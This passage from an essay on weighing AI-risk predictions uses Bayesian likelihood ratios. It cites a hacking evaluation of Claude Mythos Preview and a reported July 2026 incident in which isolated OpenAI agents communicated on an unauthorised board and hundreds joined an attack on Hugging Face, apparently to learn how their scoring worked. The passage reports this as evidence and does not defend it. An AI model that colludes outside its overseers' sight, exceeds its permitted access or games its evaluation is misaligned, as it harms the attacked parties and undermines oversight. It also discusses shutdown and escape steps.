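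This defence works only for modest warnings. If Ann had said 20% a year, twenty quiet years would be strong evidence against her estimate. A fair comparison of Ann and Bob would use events common enough for both to be wrong sometimes, such as minor leaks or, in AI, test results and incidents.

### Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Critics suspected hype, as they had with GPT-2 seven years earlier, and a company's praise for its own product is weak evidence.

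The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't sell AI, then ran its own tests. In one, Mythos Preview had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. It completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The institute would probably have found nothing remarkable if Anthropic had invented the model's hacking abilities, so this result is strong evidence that it didn't. The institute warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. It also doesn't show why Anthropic restricted the model. Caution and publicity may both have played a part.

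The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence about behaviour as well as ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an investigation in August. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

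Experts disagree about whether people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, and this can be checked step by step. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that they can. But people must first know which system is misbehaving, so the reassurance depends on their finding out in time. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Once OpenAI knew, it could contain them.

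Field also found that 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources or their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts, so some of them may have dismissed an argument they hadn't examined. But people who find an argument convincing are also more likely to study it, and the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

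METR's account fits the warning that a capable system will pursue a goal by means its makers never approved. It also fits a less frightening explanation, that the agents looked for a way to get high scores because training had rewarded them for it. The agents were not trying to harm people in either case.

### What a correct prediction is worth

Suppose that people who warn about AI said in advance that there was a 70% chance of a certain incident within two years, and that sceptics said 20%. If the incident happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.20, or 3.5, in favour of the warners' account of how AI systems behave. A listener who began at odds of 1 to 9 on that account, which is 10%, should move to 3.5 to 9, or 28%. If a second, independent event with the same forecasts also happens, the result is

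1/9 × 3.5 × 3.5 ≈ 1.36

which is a probability of about 58%. Two successful predictions have turned an unlikely account into one that is more likely than not.

Real cases rarely give such a clean result, because the two events may share a cause. Mythos Preview's test results and the attack on Hugging Face both depended on AI systems becoming good at hacking, so a sceptic would have found the attack less surprising after seeing the test results. If warners would then have given the attack a 90% chance and sceptics 80%, the second ratio is only about 1.1.

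In the tournament, the experts' probabilities for the Olympiad and the three written tests were between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. All four results came from the same general improvement in AI, so together they may deserve little more weight than one of them, even though multiplying the four ratios gives about 65.

Another weakness is that people often reconstruct the forecasts afterwards. Warners had said for years that AI systems might pursue goals in unapproved ways, but few had attached a probability and a date. After the attack, people can easily believe that sceptics would have said 20%, when they might have said 50%. If so, the ratio for each event falls from 3.5 to 1.4. Warners may also remember the predictions that came true and forget the others. If warners give an event a 70% chance, sceptics give it 20%, and it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.80,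 or 0.375, so one failure almost cancels out one success.

| Two predictions, starting from 10% | Combined ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both come true, independent | 12.25 | 58% |
| Both come true, the second mostly follows from the first | 3.9 | 30% |
| Both come true, but sceptics would really have said 50% | 2.0 | 18% |
| One comes true and one fails | 1.3 | 13% |

The 58% is the probability that the warners are right about how AI systems misbehave, not the probability of extinction. For extinction to follow, a misbehaving system would still have to become far more capable, escape control permanently, and do something that kills everyone. Suppose a listener gives those further steps a 10% chance of all happening if the warners' account is right, and almost none if it is wrong. Two independent successes would then raise the listener's estimate of extinction from 1% to about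 6%. To raise it much further, warners would need evidence about the later steps. Sceptics who want to lower it need to say which of those steps would fail and how anyone could tell.
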